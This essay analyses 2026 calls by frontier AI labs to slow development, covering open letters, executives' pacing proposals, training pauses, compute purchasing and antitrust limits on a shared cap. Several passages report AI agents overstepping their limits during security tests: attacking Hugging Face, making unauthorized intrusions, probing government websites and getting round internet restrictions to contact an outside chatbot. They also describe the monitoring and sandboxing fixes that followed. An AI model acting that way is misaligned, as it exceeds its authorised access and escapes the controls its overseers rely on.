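OpenAI had taken a different position the day before, writing that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*). That position leaves the decision to governments and lets OpenAI carry on until they act.

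By late July the two companies were backing the same appeal, an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" signed by more than 1,200 employees of leading AI developers. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi) reprints it in full. The signatories wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. They asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they did not ask any company to slow down yet.

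OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, so their employees could sign it without opposing their employers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios. Thezvi quotes counts showing that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff signed, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of those at Google and its AI lab DeepMind. The staff totals come from LinkedIn, so these shares are rough. Several of the most senior people signed, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Thezvi found SpaceXAI conspicuously missing. The letter is decent evidence that people inside the race feel pressure from rivals, but it doesn't show much about what their companies would give up to escape it.

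In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) gives the most direct account of how rivalry leads to spending. He writes that OpenAI came to see around 2017 that progress depended on computing power, and then sought much more of it than planned. The company believed this was the only way to be at the frontier of research and influence what AI does to the world. It now directs its research towards recursive self-improvement for the same reason. But Pachocki does not think greatly accelerating research is the right choice for researchers collectively.

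Pachocki, who helps make the decisions, is describing something close to a prisoner's dilemma. His account doesn't show how much of the compute OpenAI would have bought without rivals, since this research would need a great deal of it anyway. His strongest argument for continuing to train smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against dangerous uses of other AI, which is only partly a concern about competitors. A limit on the leading developers would reduce that need but not remove it, because criminals could still misuse models that already exist.

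Within a week, on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." In an earlier essay, he had called the idea of substantially slowing the technology untenable, partly because authoritarian countries would keep going. His stated reasons for the new view are that AI has begun to speed up its own development and that, during a security test in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

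His plan has three steps. First, each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Finally, their governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Evaluators may expose some of its secrets and embarrass it, but they don't slow its research or reduce its spending on compute. The steps that would slow it down depend on other companies and governments.

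Thezvi doubts that every kind of restraint has to wait for rivals. He argues that developers invest too little in safety even for their own interests. If moving resources to safety slowed improvements in raw capability a little, he would expect AI to spread more widely and sell better. If he is right, a developer could slow down slightly without losing anything, even without a cap or a promise from its rivals.

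### How other executives answered

Altman agreed with Amodei on the same day and promised to admit independent evaluators too. The next day, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, he wrote that the industry needn't wait for legislation or an exemption from antitrust law, which bars companies from agreeing not to compete. Amodei thinks that some forms of coordination will need government support, and Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent a joint pause. These views are compatible because a company can admit evaluators on its own, whereas a shared limit on speed requires an agreement between rivals. Altman's promise is therefore legally easy to keep, and keeping it would burden OpenAI little.

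Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote "Dario is right" and shared a July interview in which he had suggested that developers review one another's models before release (Sharma, 2026, *From AI race to AI brakes*). In 2023 Musk signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, then publicly launched xAI later that year, which is a reason to give his endorsement little weight. SpaceXAI had the least compute of the five developers at the end of 2025. It might gain from a pause that stopped the leaders while it caught up, but it would lose that chance under a cap that froze everyone's share. Musk's agreement that AI should slow down therefore doesn't show which kind of limit he would accept.

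Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that Amodei's essay pointed towards "the right path forward" and linked it to his own proposal for a standards body to test frontier models. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, backed independent auditors and efforts to make the idea "more than just talk", and said that a handful of entities must not control AI. None of the four executives offered to buy less compute in these responses.

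Meta's chief scientist signed the July letter, but Zuckerberg has argued publicly for spending early, which would lead the company to expand faster. Meta's budget is better evidence of what it intends than the signature, which doesn't commit the company to anything.

### Safety as the stated reason

Almost all these appeals argue for slowing down on safety grounds and don't mention cost. Favaro and Clark mention that a sudden shortage of compute or electricity would make investment more expensive for developers, but they don't suggest slowing down to save money. Hsiao (2026) observes in *AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race* that developers must pay for one research cycle after another while also finding enough machines to serve their customers. He writes that a coordinated slowdown could ease the financial pressure on them, but public evidence does not show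 that cost pressure motivated the appeals.

Their silence about cost doesn't rule it out as a motive either. A company preparing to sell shares would worry investors if it admitted it wanted help to stop spending. Competition authorities would take an interest if rivals said they wanted to cut spending together to earn more. So an executive who cared mainly about cost would have good reason to talk about safety, just as one who cared only about safety would.

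The executives' proposals are more informative than the reasons they gave. Someone trying to save money would ask for an early limit on total compute, but neither proposal would by itself cancel a data centre. Pachocki asks for safety requirements that a developer must meet before it can continue scaling up, and a developer that met them could keep buying compute as fast as it liked. Amodei says that pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress.

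The timing gives some support to the same conclusion. Anthropic published its June essay during its first quarter with an operating profit, and the September appeals followed a summer of security incidents. If money were the main concern, developers would probably have pressed their appeals harder when investors grew nervous. But investors weren't clearly nervous until October, when Alphabet, Amazon and Meta all lost market value after reporting their spending, so later statements will be a better test.

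### The dispute over motives

Many critics suspect that the leading developers have a different commercial motive, which is to protect their position. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, called the proposed coordination "a cartel by any other name". David Sacks, a former adviser to President Trump on AI, told the companies to "stop pretending the motivation to slow down is purely altruistic". Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the developers their chips, said shortly before Amodei's September essay that AI companies stress security because they plan to sell security products. Gomez and Huang have their own interests, since Cohere competes with the large developers and Nvidia would sell fewer chips if they slowed down.

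In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions, because Amodei is "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf argues that all the proposals benefit Anthropic, which already does the testing and auditing that it wants governments to require of everyone. He also doubts that embedded evaluators could stay independent, because they would depend on the industry if it paid them well and would eventually apply for jobs there if it paid them badly. Bank supervisors can do similar work, he notes, only because the government requires banks to let them in.

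The charge that Anthropic is protecting its lead is hard to test, because "lead" can refer to compute or to commercial success. Epoch AI judged that Anthropic had less compute than OpenAI throughout 2025, so a growth cap based on that year would have frozen Anthropic in second place or lower. But Karpf thinks Anthropic is now winning the commercial race. A company in that position would rather slow the improvement of models than freeze shares of compute. Someone worried about safety would also ask for slower improvement, and Anthropic's proposals fit both motives.

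Another suspicion is that Anthropic's appeals were meant to help it sell shares. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus called the June essay a rhetorical play ahead of the company's listing. He said Anthropic wanted people to discuss a pause it didn't intend to make, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic says AI can build itself, asks rivals to slow down*. Warnings that AI is about to transform the world could make an AI company's shares seem more valuable, but saying it may have to slow down could also put off investors who are paying for growth. Anthropic sold its shares successfully in November, which shows that the appeals didn't scare buyers away, but not that they attracted any.

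Amodei's defenders reply that he wanted regulation before it could have helped him. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, notes that Amodei called for safety rules long before he had the power to impose them, and considers him mostly honest. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* calls the idea that big companies are keeping competitors out "a charge, not a proven motive". The political economist Andrew Hall, quoted by Outlook Business, found Anthropic's June proposal less far-fetched than it would have seemed not long ago.

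Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, put the most obvious objection to the July signatories: "It is their company. They could just stop." Sacks likewise asked why the companies needed the government at all. But in both an assurance game and a prisoner's dilemma, a player that stops while the others continue does badly, so sincere and insincere companies alike can be expected to refuse to stop alone. The objection is stronger for steps that would put a developer at little disadvantage, such as thezvi's shift of resources towards safety.

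Even if the executives are sincere, they might not keep to a shared limit. Cowen (2026), in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, rejects the standard idea of regulatory capture, in which companies bend rules to their own benefit. Drawing on a forthcoming book by the journalist Kevin Roose, he writes that Amodei, Altman and Musk each believe the others can't be trusted with extremely powerful AI, and that each sincerely thinks it would be best for the world if his own company won.

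The RAND model of two rival countries shows why such beliefs could make the race harder to stop. A player gains more from accelerating alone if it thinks its rival's victory would be worse. In the earlier example, that gain was 16, less than the shared harm of 25, so the player preferred to wait as long as its rival did. If it distrusts its rival so much that it values losing at −40 instead of 20, accelerating alone still raises its chance of winning by 20 percentage points, but the gain is now 0.2 × (100 + 40), or 28, which is more than the harm. The assurance game then becomes a prisoner's dilemma, even though the value of winning is still 100.

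If Cowen is right, saving money on compute would also matter less to these executives than it would in a simple contest for profit. A chief executive who thinks a rival's victory would be a disaster for the world won't give up much chance of winning to save money next year. He might accept a cap if it kept his company ahead, but his rivals would then have the same reason to refuse it.

### What would be better evidence

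The clearest sign that a developer wants a shared limit would be lobbying for one that also binds it. Anthropic has gone some way towards this. In June, Amodei called for the government to have the power to block dangerous AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Under his plan, summarised in *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026), outside testers would have to examine every frontier model above a compute threshold, and the government could stop unsafe releases. Such a law could cost Anthropic revenue if one of its models failed. However, the threshold only determines which models need testing, so developers could expand their compute as quickly as before.

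OpenAI's record on binding rules is more mixed. Altman has welcomed consistent federal safety requirements and promised to admit evaluators. But Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports a claim by Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, that OpenAI worked to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory third-party audits in states including Massachusetts. If he is right, OpenAI may reasonably prefer one national rule to many state ones, or it may prefer audits that it can stop when it likes. Support from OpenAI for a federal law with compulsory audits and penalties would be good evidence for the first explanation.

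Audits would be more convincing if the evaluators could publish their findings and the company could not fire them or control their pay. To check a compute limit, they would also have to see how much compute the company uses and for what. Rivals could learn from those figures how the company divides its machines between research and customers, so a developer that published them before being forced to would be giving up something valuable.

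None of this is support for a growth cap. Favaro and Clark's essay, the July letter and Pachocki's essay don't propose limiting how much compute a developer may add each year. Amodei's second step would limit "unchecked AI progress", which could cover many kinds of rule, and he doesn't mention compute when describing it. A developer may have backed a growth cap less prominently or in private, so the absence of a cap from these appeals is only weak evidence that all the developers would oppose one.

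Developers' future contracts may reveal more about their views on a cap than their future essays do. Anthropic's large compute contracts have no reported clause that would let it exit if a new law limited compute. Suppliers may have refused to offer one. A developer that seriously expected or hoped for a cap would want such a clause in its next contract and would probably have to pay more to get it.

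## Examine what happened when one developer held back

Developers have occasionally held back without waiting for their rivals to agree. Anthropic bought compute more cautiously than OpenAI in 2025, and both companies interrupted some of their training in 2026. If they are in a prisoner's dilemma, a developer that holds back alone should lose business to its rivals instead of prompting them to hold back too.

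### How cautiously Anthropic bought compute

In December 2025, Amodei said that some AI companies were "YOLO-ing", or spending recklessly. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year, but he planned for the low end of expectations, according to Storyboard18's *Anthropic Chief Dario Amodei warns of AI bubble*.

He explained the calculation two months later in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Developers have to reserve data centres a year or two ahead. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026, and tenfold growth each year would take it to $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. If Anthropic bought $1 trillion of compute a year and revenue came to only $800 billion, "no hedge on earth" could save it from bankruptcy. It therefore bought less compute than tenfold growth would require and accepted that it might have to turn customers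 away.

Patel objected that the larger purchase would be worth making if a competitor was making it. Amodei agreed that it would bring some gain, but said that a company buying so much might go bankrupt first. His answer suggests that a developer that rents its machines may do better to fall behind than to match a rival's spending. In the four-lab example, a lab facing three heavy spenders also does better to fall behind if the prize is below $1,400 billion.

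But Anthropic was cautious only by the industry's standards. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic was buying about as much as the biggest players. In April 2026, OpenAI estimated that Anthropic had ended 2025 with 1.4 gigawatts of computing capacity, measured by the electricity it draws, according to taekim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. OpenAI expected that to reach seven or eight gigawatts by the end of 2027. Growth of 58% a year would have taken it to only 3.5 gigawatts by then. Newer chips also do more work with the same electricity, so Anthropic's compute would grow faster than its capacity in gigawatts.

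### Usage limits and OpenAI's response

On 26 March 2026, Anthropic made subscribers' five-hour allowances run out faster during peak weekday hours but left weekly allowances unchanged. One of its engineers expected about 7% of users to reach limits they would not have reached before, according to TechRadar's *Claude serre la vis sur son utilisation aux heures de pointe*. PYMNTS's *AI Usage Limits Are Becoming the New Reality for Consumers* reports that Anthropic had also temporarily doubled allowances outside peak hours. Anthropic was trying to move usage to quieter times more than to reduce it.

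OpenAI responded by promising to double its own limits, according to *AI's compute wars* in Axios. On 8 April it sent investors a memo with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame". The Edge Singapore reports that OpenAI claimed to have tripled its capacity to 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 and expected to reach about 30 by 2030. OpenAI told investors that its lead over Anthropic was widening.

OpenAI therefore tried to profit from its rival's shortage, as a player in a prisoner's dilemma would. But the memo is weak evidence of how large its advantage was. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026) notes that critics had called OpenAI's building programme too costly, so the company had reason to present it as foresight. OpenAI was also short of compute. It had scaled back its video generator, Sora, to free machines for its main services, according to Broadband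 Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges ‘Bubble’ Narrative* (2026).

### Why Anthropic then bought more

OpenAI's offer of higher limits came before some of Anthropic's later purchases but probably didn't cause most of them. By 9 April, Anthropic had pledged $50 billion for American data centres and enlarged its deal with Google and the chip company Broadcom. Companies seldom negotiate contracts of that size in two weeks, so the talks had probably begun before OpenAI's offer.

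Demand is enough to explain Anthropic's compute shortage. Amodei said in May that Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth, but that revenue and usage had grown at an annualized rate of 80-fold in the first quarter, as Fortune (2026) reported. Tenfold growth over a year means 1.8-fold growth in a quarter, whereas 80-fold means threefold. Starting from $9 billion a year, Anthropic's revenue rate would have reached about $27 billion by the end of March, rather than the expected $16 billion or so. Amodei had also said in February that Anthropic's compute purchases would not support the full tenfold growth, so it might have run short even if its forecast had been right.

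On 6 May, Anthropic announced that it would lease all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. It ended the peak-hour restriction the same day, less than six weeks after introducing it, and doubled the five-hour limits on its coding tool for paying subscribers. Anthropic could reverse its caution quickly only because a rival had spare capacity. Musk said he was willing to lease the site to a competitor because SpaceXAI had already moved its training to a newer one, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*.

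Holding back cost Anthropic something, but it is hard to say how much. Its revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, so any customers it lost did not stop it from growing. Buying late also seems to have been expensive, since Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter. Broadband Breakfast reported in April that the price of renting Nvidia chips had risen about 48% in recent months. If Anthropic paid a premium of that size, about $1.6 billion of the $5.0 billion came from not booking earlier. In return, it would have owed less if demand had been weaker than expected.

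Investors seem to have liked Anthropic's caution. Axios, citing Bloomberg, reported that Anthropic had proved its spending discipline, while OpenAI's heavy spending was reducing demand for its shares. This episode therefore doesn't support the fear that investors will abandon any developer that spends less than its rivals.

Anthropic held back to protect itself from bankruptcy, so it didn't need an agreement to do so. Once customers arrived, it had no reason to keep holding back, whatever OpenAI did. In the four-lab example, a lab switches from low to high spending if the prize turns out to be larger than it thought, even if its costs and rivals stay the same. That explains Anthropic's behavior at least as well as the idea that it gave up restraint because its rivals refused to join in.

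### Promises to pause training

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading lab stopped. The letter gave the labs no way to check on one another, so their refusal doesn't show what they would do if they could check. The pause also wouldn't have prevented them from buying chips to use afterwards.

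Anthropic later promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to strengthen its safeguards if a model could give people with basic technical knowledge significant help in making biological weapons. If it couldn't do so immediately, it would have to weaken the model or postpone its release.

In February 2025, staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might be that dangerous. He held it back for nearly a week of tests while competitors hurried to launch their own models and Anthropic was closing a large funding round. The staff concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it. Amodei called the delay "painful" because of market pressure, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. A promise to stop for as long as safeguards were inadequate could mean a much longer delay and become very expensive.

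Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A developer with a significant lead can pause and stay in first place, so the new condition spares Anthropic from pausing when doing so would set it back most. But when several developers are only months apart, few of them will ever have a lead that large. Rivals have even less reason to rely on the remaining promise because Anthropic decides whether its lead is significant.

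The Next Web reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic withheld its most powerful model from the public, called for a coordinated slowdown, and then released the model anyway.

### The pauses after the summer's incidents

OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted training after their agents broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. On 18 August, OpenAI said it had put a two-week pause on the practice and scoring rounds that prepare its latest models for release. It wrote in *Path to Astra* that it kept the largest such run it had planned on hold until 28 August. Six days after restarting that run, OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time.

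Anthropic also paused some training and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Its product teams stopped developing new features, and each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its usual job. The two companies were slowing some work, "but neither is stopping", according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

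Both companies also improved their controls. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's new monitoring tools were meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity and to pause the model if nobody resolved the alert in that time. Anthropic cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters and built a system that blocks attempts to escape a test environment.

The pauses overlapped, but neither company necessarily followed the other. OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face on 21 July, and Anthropic disclosed its own models' intrusions on 30 July, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Each had an urgent fault to repair whether or not the other paused.

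The third quarter doesn't show that pausing hurt the companies' competitive positions, either. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed, but OpenAI, which had also paused, did well. thezvi gives other reasons for Anthropic's difficulties, including customers' dislike of several Opus models and data-retention rules that put them off its Fable model. The halt to new features may have contributed, but both companies paused in the same summer, so they don't provide a clean comparison.

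OpenAI's next pause was broader. It stopped the remaining training of its most capable models, as well as evaluating and running them with tools. It set no end date and said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The Press Trust of India reported that the pause followed an incident on 20 September, in which an agent in a training run got round internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites.

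On 28 September, OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, KTVU reports. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October. It probably lost more from this decision than from the two weeks in August, since it gave up a new product. But the new model was an improvement on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI could keep selling, so it kept its place in the market.

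### Anthropic's delay in November

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic, without waiting for others, had moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. The company would use the delay of at least six weeks to improve security and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches human intentions, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

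Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had improved the filters that detect misuse. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei called these steps experiments, not permanent commitments. They still go further than Anthropic's October prospectus. As thezvi reads it, Anthropic told investors it would admit outside evaluators unilaterally, but other forms of pacing had to apply to the whole industry.

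Six weeks is a long time when, as Amodei noted, only a few months usually separate the American developers and their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to twelve months, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic also stopped releasing new models when its rivals had recent ones. OpenAI had begun rolling out GPT-6 Astra in September, and Google had announced Gemini 4 Argon at the end of that month, with restricted access at first.

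That delay is short compared with what a growth cap would impose. Suppose a developer's training compute would otherwise grow fivefold a year. If a cap held that growth to 58% a year, the developer would end the first year with the compute it would otherwise have had after about three and a half months. It would be more than eight months behind, and the delay would grow each year after that.

### What a 14-day wait would slow

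Anthropic's other new rule targets recursive self-improvement. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make later models more capable. Staff can still use it for safety and security work. Amodei suggested that a law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days and said Anthropic might lengthen its own.

The effect of waiting depends on how much better the new model is at research. Researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait, so they lose only the additional speed. If the new model would make research s times as fast, they lose d × (1 − 1/s) days of work at the new speed by waiting d days.

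| Research speed with the new model | Lost in a 14-day wait | Lost in a 60-day wait | Lost in a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times as fast | 1.3 days | 5.5 days | 8.2 days |
| 1.5 times as fast | 4.7 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |

The wait therefore slows the developer little when each model speeds up research only slightly, and slows it more as the danger of runaway self-improvement grows. Even then, it can't delay the developer by more than 14 days per model. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with AI's help. A two-week wait per model wouldn't reverse much of that speedup.

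Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, made a similar objection to the proposed law. He said that even its longer waiting periods would not stop progress from "dramatically accelerating", according to Common Dreams. Two researchers at the AI Futures Project objected to the plan to approve models one by one. They argued that nobody knows how to reliably determine how dangerous a model may become, so companies could continue dangerously with official approval.

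Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI agreed with much of the essay but doubted that Anthropic would support such a law. He said the only federal bill its lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft that would have overridden some state AI laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models. Amodei has promised to make stronger legislation one of his priorities, so Anthropic's response to the next serious bill will show whether Bullock is right.

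Shareholders did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares had fallen below their $83 offer price the week before, but rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement to close at $106.45, WPXI reports. The shares had already swung widely in their first days of trading, so the announcement may not explain the rise. Investors may also have decided that a six-week delay was too short to matter. Amodei, however, called the delays costly, Scripps News reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

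### Why developers rarely hold back

Losing customers is the danger a developer can see most directly. OpenAI advertised higher usage limits when Anthropic imposed stricter ones, and most of Anthropic's revenue comes from models less than six months old. Anthropic could ration usage in spring 2026 and still grow quickly, partly because its rivals were also short of compute. The same limits would probably have driven away more customers if those rivals had had plenty to spare.

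There is less evidence that restraint drives away staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that many people joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them, and says those companies then take more interest in that practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top", in which developers copy one another's good practices to compete for staff, customers and public approval.

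So far, rivals have copied a step that doesn't slow them down much. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators, but thezvi writes that the companies have not given these evaluators the same access as employees, partly to protect their intellectual property. If companies are already unwilling to share secrets with evaluators, they would probably be even less willing to pause a training run to impress recruits.

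A short pause is easier to accept than a long one because developers fear giving a rival a decisive lead. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* assumes that a year's head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5. On that assumption, one of three evenly matched developers would reduce its chance of winning from 33% to 31% by pausing alone for six weeks, and to 17% by pausing alone for a year. If a small lead were more decisive than the paper assumes, even a six-week pause could reduce that chance substantially.

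Developers may also think that the world would be less safe if they fell behind. In June, Anthropic warned that slowing down alone could backfire if less cautious developers continued (Reuters, *Anthropic says AI labs need coordinated plan to halt development*, 2026). Amodei adds that a leading company has more influence over how others behave. A developer that believes this will see a long pause as dangerous as well as expensive, and its rivals may believe the same about themselves.

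Thezvi objects that Anthropic's effort to stay ahead also makes its rivals hurry. Amodei accepts that being ahead accelerates the field, and says a company can still set an example from second place, though less effectively. The belief that the safest developer should lead is therefore a weak reason for that developer to refuse to fall slightly behind, but a stronger reason to refuse a long pause that would leave it far behind.

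### Why the pauses left compute purchases alone

Anthropic's accounts show that a developer can restrain training while buying more compute. Its compute bill rose by nearly 80% in the third quarter of 2026, when it paused some training and stopped work on new features. The delay announced in November doesn't cancel any purchases, and Anthropic is setting up new computing systems to protect its models from theft. OpenAI's accounts are not public, but the pauses it announced applied to training, tool use and releases, not to orders for machines.

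Developers had little to gain from cutting orders during a pause. Most of their contracts require them to pay for the machines anyway, and when customers are waiting, developers can use some of the idle training capacity to serve them, so a pause costs less than the compute bill suggests. Developers also didn't need to own fewer chips to repair the faults, such as open internet access and poor monitoring.

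The repairs help explain why some of the pauses were short. OpenAI could restart its August training when it had better controls, and Anthropic's teams could return to their usual work when they met the company's own security criteria. It is less clear whether OpenAI's September pause and Anthropic's halt to new releases will be short, because both will end when a condition is met rather than on a set date. They could last much longer than six weeks if the safeguards are hard to build.

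Orders for compute, by contrast, are for machines that a developer will need in a year or more. A company that expects to resume training in weeks would be foolish to give up its place in the queue. An analyst at the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, quoted in *AI's compute wars*, warned that Anthropic might have to accept lower-quality compute because OpenAI was reserving the best supply. If Anthropic cancelled an order during a pause, OpenAI could take the machines and still have them when the pause ended.

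## Work out what would make a shared limit hold

If several developers agreed to order less compute, each would need a reason to trust the others. In the four-lab example, a lab that breaks a shared limit while its rivals keep to it earns $340 billion that year instead of $250 billion. If the labs have only promised to hold back, the rivals' main response is to start racing again, which leaves every lab with $100 billion a year.

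### When the threat of another race is enough

Breaking the limit gains a lab $90 billion at first and costs it $150 billion in every later year. Whether that deters it depends on how much it cares about later profits. Let δ be what a dollar of next year's profit is worth to the lab today, which economists call a discount factor. If the rivals notice after one year and then race for good, keeping to the limit is at least as profitable as cheating when

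250 / (1 − δ) ≥ 340 + 100δ / (1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 250 ≥ 340 − 240δ, so δ must be at least 90/240, or 0.375. Investors who want a return of 25% a year have a discount factor of 0.8, so most companies should pass this test easily.

If the rivals take L years to notice, the cheater collects $340 billion in each of those years, and the condition becomes δ^L ≥ 0.375. At a discount factor of 0.8, a four-year delay meets the condition (0.8⁴ is 0.41), but a five-year delay does not (0.8⁵ is 0.33). The rivals also need time to respond, since developers usually book compute 12 to 18 months ahead. But the cheater must also book compute, often from companies that supply its rivals, so a large order might not stay secret for long.

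Racing permanently would also hurt the labs that kept their promise, so they might prefer to forgive the cheater. But one year of racing would be enough to deter cheating. It would cost the cheater $150 billion, which at a discount factor of 0.8 is worth $120 billion a year earlier, more than the $90 billion gained by cheating.

The threat works badly on a developer that is short of money. A lab with a 50% chance of failing within the year, whatever it does, has to halve its discount factor from 0.8 to 0.4. It would still keep its promise if its rivals noticed cheating within a year, but not if they took two. A private limit is therefore weakest in a financial crisis, when developers might most want one. The threat also fails against a lab that would rather race, like the small lab in the earlier example, which earned $80 billion under frozen shares and expected $100 billion from open competition.

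A fixed end date is also a problem. In the last year of the limit, the labs have no future cooperation to lose, so all of them cheat. Each lab can foresee this, so none has a reason to comply the year before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. A private limit would need an end date that nobody could predict.

The AI Futures Project similarly compares a voluntary agreement among companies on a level of risk to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. If the companies all trusted the risk assessments, they could slow down step by step. But the group calls this very fragile, because any one company could send everyone back to racing.

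### When a cheater could win for good

So far, the cheater has always had to face its rivals again. But if AI speeds up its own development, a lab that raced in secret might get so far ahead that nobody could punish it. Let q be the chance that one year of cheating wins the whole market permanently. The winner then collects $1,600 billion a year and spends $150 billion, so it keeps $1,450 billion. If no lab can win outright in any other way, the cheater can expect an average of 100 + 1,350q in each later year instead of 100. The condition becomes

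δ ≥ 90 / (240 − 1,350q).

If cheating gives a lab a 5% chance of winning, the limit holds only if the lab's discount factor is at least 0.52. With a 10% chance, it must be at least 0.86. Above about 11%, a lab would cheat even if it valued next year's profit as much as this year's. These percentages depend on invented payoffs, but a small chance of a very large prize would strain most private agreements.

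Catching a cheating lab sooner gives it less time to profit or to win. If a year of cheating gave a lab a 10% chance of winning, and that chance built up evenly over the year, a lab caught after a month would have had less than a 1% chance.

### What antitrust law allows

To catch a cheater that quickly, developers would have to agree on what to report and who checks it, and that agreement might be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits for competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, usually including agreements to limit output, as illegal per se, whatever their justification. A compute cap would limit how many customers developers can serve and how fast they can improve their models, so a court might well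 treat it as illegal per se too.

Even under the rule of reason, a good cause might not justify limiting competition. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lower the quality of engineering and endanger the public. As Felstead recounts, the court called this defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

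Felstead mainly argues that the features that make a pause work also help prove that an agreement exists. A pause needs firm commitments, notice of violations, verification and penalties, and a court could read these as the terms of a deal between competitors. He discusses a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which, if one company's model fails a safety test, other companies stop work on similar models. The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit.

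| Arrangement | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead | Effect on cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing, with each developer deciding for itself | Little, because there is no agreement | None, since any developer can resume when it likes |
| A shared auditor, with a separate contract for each developer | Easier to defend, but one developer's failed test still limits another's output | Quicker detection, with penalties only if the contracts include them |
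| A formal agreement between developers | High, because a court may see a plain limit on output | Deterrence if detection is quick, though a court may refuse to enforce the terms |
| A statute that imposes the limit | Largely disappears, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy | Deterrence if the penalties are large enough |

The legal risk would remain even if a friendly federal government declined to sue. Private plaintiffs could bring class actions and claim three times their losses, and state attorneys general could bring their own cases.

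Developers also have little official guidance. In December 2024, the federal agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They asked for comments on new ones in February 2026 but had issued none by the summer, according to AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel*. The old guidelines would probably not have protected a cap. The benefits they recognised included products that are "cheaper, more valuable to consumers, or brought to market faster", as quoted in Felstead (2025), *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. A limit on compute would tend to make products more expensive, less valuable or slower to reach the market.

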